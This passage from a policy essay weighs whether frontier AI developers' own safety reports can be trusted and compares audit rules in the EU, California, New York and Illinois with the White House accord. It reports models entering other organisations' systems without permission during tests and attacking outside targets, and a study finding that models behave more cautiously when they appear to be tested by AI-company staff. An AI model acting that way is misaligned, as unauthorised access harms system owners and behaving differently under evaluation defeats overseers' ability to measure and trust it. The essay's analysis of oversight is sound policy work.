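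Developers also publish findings that embarrass them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during tests, and that Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents. These admissions are believable, but they don't show that a company has disclosed everything. The owners of the other systems might have discovered the intrusions anyway, so the companies had a reason to disclose them first. A company has less reason to volunteer a worrying result that only its own staff have seen.

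A better objection is that a safety failure would hurt the developer too. A vendor of text detectors loses little when a student is falsely accused, while a developer whose model helped cause a disaster could lose its business. This gives the developer a strong reason to test its models well but a weaker reason to publish the results, and the developer would still bear only part of the harm.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying a model for more safety work would cost its developer $500 million, and that releasing it now carries a 1% chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage. The developer would have to pay $10 billion of that, so its expected loss is $100 million and releasing the model now looks profitable. But the total expected loss is $1 billion, twice the cost of the delay.

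A safety report is also harder to trust than an accuracy figure because there is no public test of frontier safety like NIST's for face recognition. No government runs a safety test on that scale with questions kept hidden from developers. Britain's AI Security Institute tests some models before release, but it depends on developers for access, and testers who query a model on the developer's servers reveal their questions to the developer.

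The United States took a small step towards such testing in June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for early government access to new models. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency has a leading role. The framework provides for about a month of access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A month is much longer than the three days Apollo Research had with Astra, but developers can decline to take part, and an intelligence agency may not publish what it finds.

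The other difference is that many safety claims are about something a model cannot or will not do. If a model commits no violations in 10,000 independent test runs, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A model that handles 100 million requests a day could still commit up to about 30,000 violations a day. Even that limit holds only if the test runs resemble real requests and the model behaves the same in both.

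Claims about abilities are even harder to check, because there may be no fixed rate to measure. NIST can measure how often an algorithm misses a face in a given set of photographs at a given threshold, and the figure will be the same next year. But whether a model can help design a pathogen depends partly on how well someone prompts it and which tools they connect to it, and a user may find a better method months after the developer publishes its report.

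The third premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. Frontier developers have more reason than most vendors to find out whether their products are dangerous, but they still have commercial reasons to present the results favourably. Readers usually can't tell from the report whether a developer has done so.

### The case for self-reports

The best argument for developers' own tests is that outsiders often can't run equally good ones. OpenAI used inside knowledge and a great deal of computing power to find ways past Astra's safeguards that four outside teams had missed. Its hacking tests also produced more alarming results than an outside company's. Counting only the outside results would have made Astra look safer than OpenAI believed it was.

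Developers can also test a model throughout training, when there is still time to change it. Most outsiders see only a nearly finished version. Developers also know which exercises the model trained on, so they can avoid testing it on situations it has practised.

The technology industry has argued against compulsory audits by citing a shortage of outside expertise. In testimony against an Illinois bill, the industry group NetChoice (2026) objected that there were no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods for auditing the safety of frontier models. TechNet, which represents technology executives, argued that the judgments Illinois wanted from private companies would be highly subjective without clear national standards, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits*.

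Some critics of self-reporting agree about the shortage. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, believes an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team. He also thinks documents, however many, are of little use to auditors without access to staff. He made these remarks in an interview with Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*.

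There is also a political case for voluntary standards. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed a voluntary document from the White House and leading AI companies as a path towards self-regulation, though he thought it left questions open. Voluntary standards can change faster than statutes, which is useful in a field where tests go out of date within months.

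All this is a good reason to want developers to test their own models and to take their warnings seriously, but it does not justify accepting their reassurances unchecked. If nobody has an established method for judging a frontier model's safety, as NetChoice objects, then the developers do not have one either.

### The case against relying on them alone

In its final report, California's working group on AI policy recommended third-party audits because "transparency and independent risk assessment are essential" to align companies' incentives with the public interest, as quoted in MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution makes a similar argument about the White House's agreement with the AI companies. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), he objects that the agreement lets the companies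 define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

The scope of a company's tests matters because even sound tests can miss the situation in which its model misbehaves. Repeating OpenAI's own tests would not have revealed the attacks on outside targets that the AI Security Institute saw Astra make.

Models may also behave differently when their own developers test them. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the user appeared to work for an AI company. A developer whose staff identify themselves could therefore measure better behaviour than the public will get. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised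 the person, but that newer models' reasoning no longer does.

How much a second test helps depends on whether it would miss the same things as the first. Suppose a reader thinks there is a chance P that a model has a dangerous ability, and the developer then reports finding none. The reader's new estimate should be

P × m ÷ (P × m + (1 − P) × s)

where m is the chance that the tests miss the ability when the model has it, and s is the chance that they correctly find nothing when it doesn't. The table shows the result when P is 20% and s is 95%.

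| Tests the reader knows about | Chance the model has the ability |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Developer's tests, which miss it 80% of the time | 17% |
| Developer's tests, which miss it 30% of the time | 7% |
| The same, plus an outside test with independent errors that also misses it 30% of the time | 2% |
| The same, plus an outside test that fails whenever the developer's does | 7% |

A reassuring report from a weak test should hardly change the reader's mind. A second tester who copies the developer's prompts and tools adds almost no evidence, even if the tester has no financial tie to the company. An outside team with a smaller budget and a different approach can be more useful.

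The argument against self-reports has support inside the industry. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedding outside evaluators in frontier companies, mainly to verify that the companies were slowing down as promised. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois audit bill, according to PYMNTS. Large companies may be able to afford audits more easily than smaller rivals can, so their support may be partly self-interested.

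### What the rules require outsiders to check

Most current rules require developers to publish information but leave others to verify it. The main exceptions are the European Union's code of practice, a law in Illinois and the voluntary White House accord.

| Rule | Status | What an outsider must check | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | The model's most serious risks, with exceptions | Usually the developer |
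| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Nothing | Nobody has to hire an auditor |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Nothing | Nobody has to hire an auditor; large developers fund the regulator |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Audits from January 2028 | Compliance with the act, and internal controls | The developer |
| White House accord | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December 2026 | Whether the developer's safety controls work | The developer |

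The EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, covering its risks and the measures against them. They also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the model. They may skip this testing if the model is no riskier than one they have already shown to be safe enough, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exception could apply often if evaluators are as scarce as NetChoice suggests.

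A company may decline to sign the code, as Meta did, but must then show in another way that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, these developers can face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each new model. They must summarise their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part, according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley. The law requires no audit and caps penalties at $1 million per violation. It does protect employees who report catastrophic risks or violations, so an engineer who knows that a published result is misleading can tell the authorities without the company's permission.

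New York's original RAISE Act would have required an annual independent audit and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments signed in March 2026 removed both provisions, along with the act's protections for whistleblowers. Some later news coverage still says New York requires a one-off audit. The amended act closely follows California's law, with maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state also charges large developers part of the cost of running the office that oversees them.

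Illinois was the first state to require audits. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that large developers must hire an independent third party to audit them every year, starting in 2028, and publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. A company that misses the audit can have to pay $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work.

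That description may be too generous, because the developer still writes most of the standards. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the audits confirm that companies comply with their own standards. For Astra's protein test, an auditor could establish that OpenAI ran the test, recorded the score correctly and followed its own rule. The law does not clearly require the auditor to ask whether OpenAI had set a sensible threshold, although that choice may matter more to public safety than whether it recorded the score correctly.

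Under the White House accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on 29 September 2026 to set up four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and have an independent board committee receive the findings. On paper this goes further than the Illinois law because the auditor assesses whether the controls work.

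The accord has much weaker enforcement. Mascellino reports that it creates no new legal requirements, and that President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The companies have until 31 December 2026 to hire an auditor and until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract a month before it had settled the standards the auditor would apply.

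Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, such as an evaluator approving controls they helped to design. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may provide it, but the omissions she describes are real.

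### An auditor whom the developer chooses

Illinois lawmakers tried to address some of these conflicts in the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A version from before the governor signed it bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and forbids any payment that depends on the audit's result. The auditor must have access to all reasonably necessary materials, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

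The developer chooses the auditor and can choose another the following year. Suppose an annual audit costs $2 million and the auditor hopes to keep the client for five more years. The fee for the current audit does not depend on the result, but a critical report could put $10 million of future fees at risk.

Bond ratings show that the source of payment can change a judgment. Rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Until 1970, investors paid the main American agencies. Moody's then began charging the companies whose bonds it rated, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While investors still paid Standard & Poor's, its ratings were lower on average than Moody's. After it switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

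The comparison is persuasive because the bonds were the same and only one agency changed how it charged. Ratings also rose more for bonds likely to bring in higher fees. The study shows only that ratings paid for by the borrower are more favourable, not that they are worthless. A reader who knows the direction of the bias can partly allow for it.

The best-known failure is in financial auditing. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, and it collapsed the next year after years of misleading accounts. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling most other services to the public companies they audit. The act also made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor and created a public body to inspect audit firms. The White House accord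 includes a similar board committee but no equivalent inspection body.

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013) assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and remeasured a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard. The factories they audited then cut their emissions.

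The researchers changed several things together, so the result doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve without the second measurements. This seriously limits how far the result applies to AI, because a second inspector can remeasure chimney smoke far more easily than the risk from a language model. A state could still copy the payment method. New York and Illinois already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of regulation, and a regulator could appoint auditors and pay them from such fees. Developers would still fund the audits, but they could no longer reward an auditor for a lenient report.

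Auditors with no financial ties to a developer would still face other pressures. Amodei's evaluators would work alongside Anthropic's staff, an arrangement that Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo made the same point about auditors who have a desk in the building and go to staff drinks on Fridays. Yet he also says that auditors need access to people above all, which seems hard to get without spending time with them. Rotating auditors between companies would help, though it would waste some of what they had learned.

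Redaction is also disputed. Amodei's proposal would let Anthropic remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material from the evaluators' findings, but not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Edwards expects decisions about what to remove to be political and commercial. Some redaction is unavoidable, because a full account of how a model helped with a weapon would be dangerous. New York requires developers to describe and justify each redaction where they can, and to keep the unredacted version for five years. A regulator could compare the two versions, which makes abusive redaction riskier for the company.

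### Claims that need little trust

Readers can verify some claims without an auditor. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks every step against a small set of logical rules. Anyone can rerun the check on an ordinary computer, often within minutes. The check is the same whether the proof came from a professor, an AI system or a company with a financial interest in the result. The reader still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the author says it means, since a correct proof of the wrong theorem will also pass.

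Safety claims differ widely in how close they can come to this.

| Claim | How an outsider can check it | What the outsider must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| This theorem is true | Run the proof checker | That the formal statement matches the theorem |
| The model scores 90% on a public benchmark | Rerun the benchmark on the released model | The answer key, and that the model did not train on it |
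| The model can break into a certain browser | Watch it succeed once | Very little |
| The safeguards resist attack | Try to break them | That the attackers were good enough |
| The model misbehaved less often in the company's own work | Only with access to private records | The company's records and its monitoring program |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Try to bring the ability out | That nobody will find a better method |

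A developer's admission that its model is dangerous is often easy to confirm, because one successful demonstration proves it. Buyers and governments most want to rely on the reassuring claims lower in the table, but no single test can settle those.

Developers could still make some of these claims easier to check. Reed and colleagues found that none of three leading companies stated in advance which results would have changed its conclusion. A developer could publish its thresholds and test plan before running the tests, as the Stanford researchers did with their legal questions. If the questions are too dangerous to print, it could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from their text, which would change if anyone altered a word. An auditor who later saw the questions could use the hash to confirm that they hadn't been changed. Publishing in advance would stop a company from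 changing the threshold after seeing the score, but not from choosing an easy test.

Illinois took a small step by requiring large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, with the stated aim of helping others verify claims about models. Outsiders could then compare thresholds and results across companies without copying figures from hundreds of pages of charts. The summaries will be only as informative as the tests behind them, and developers will still choose most of those tests.
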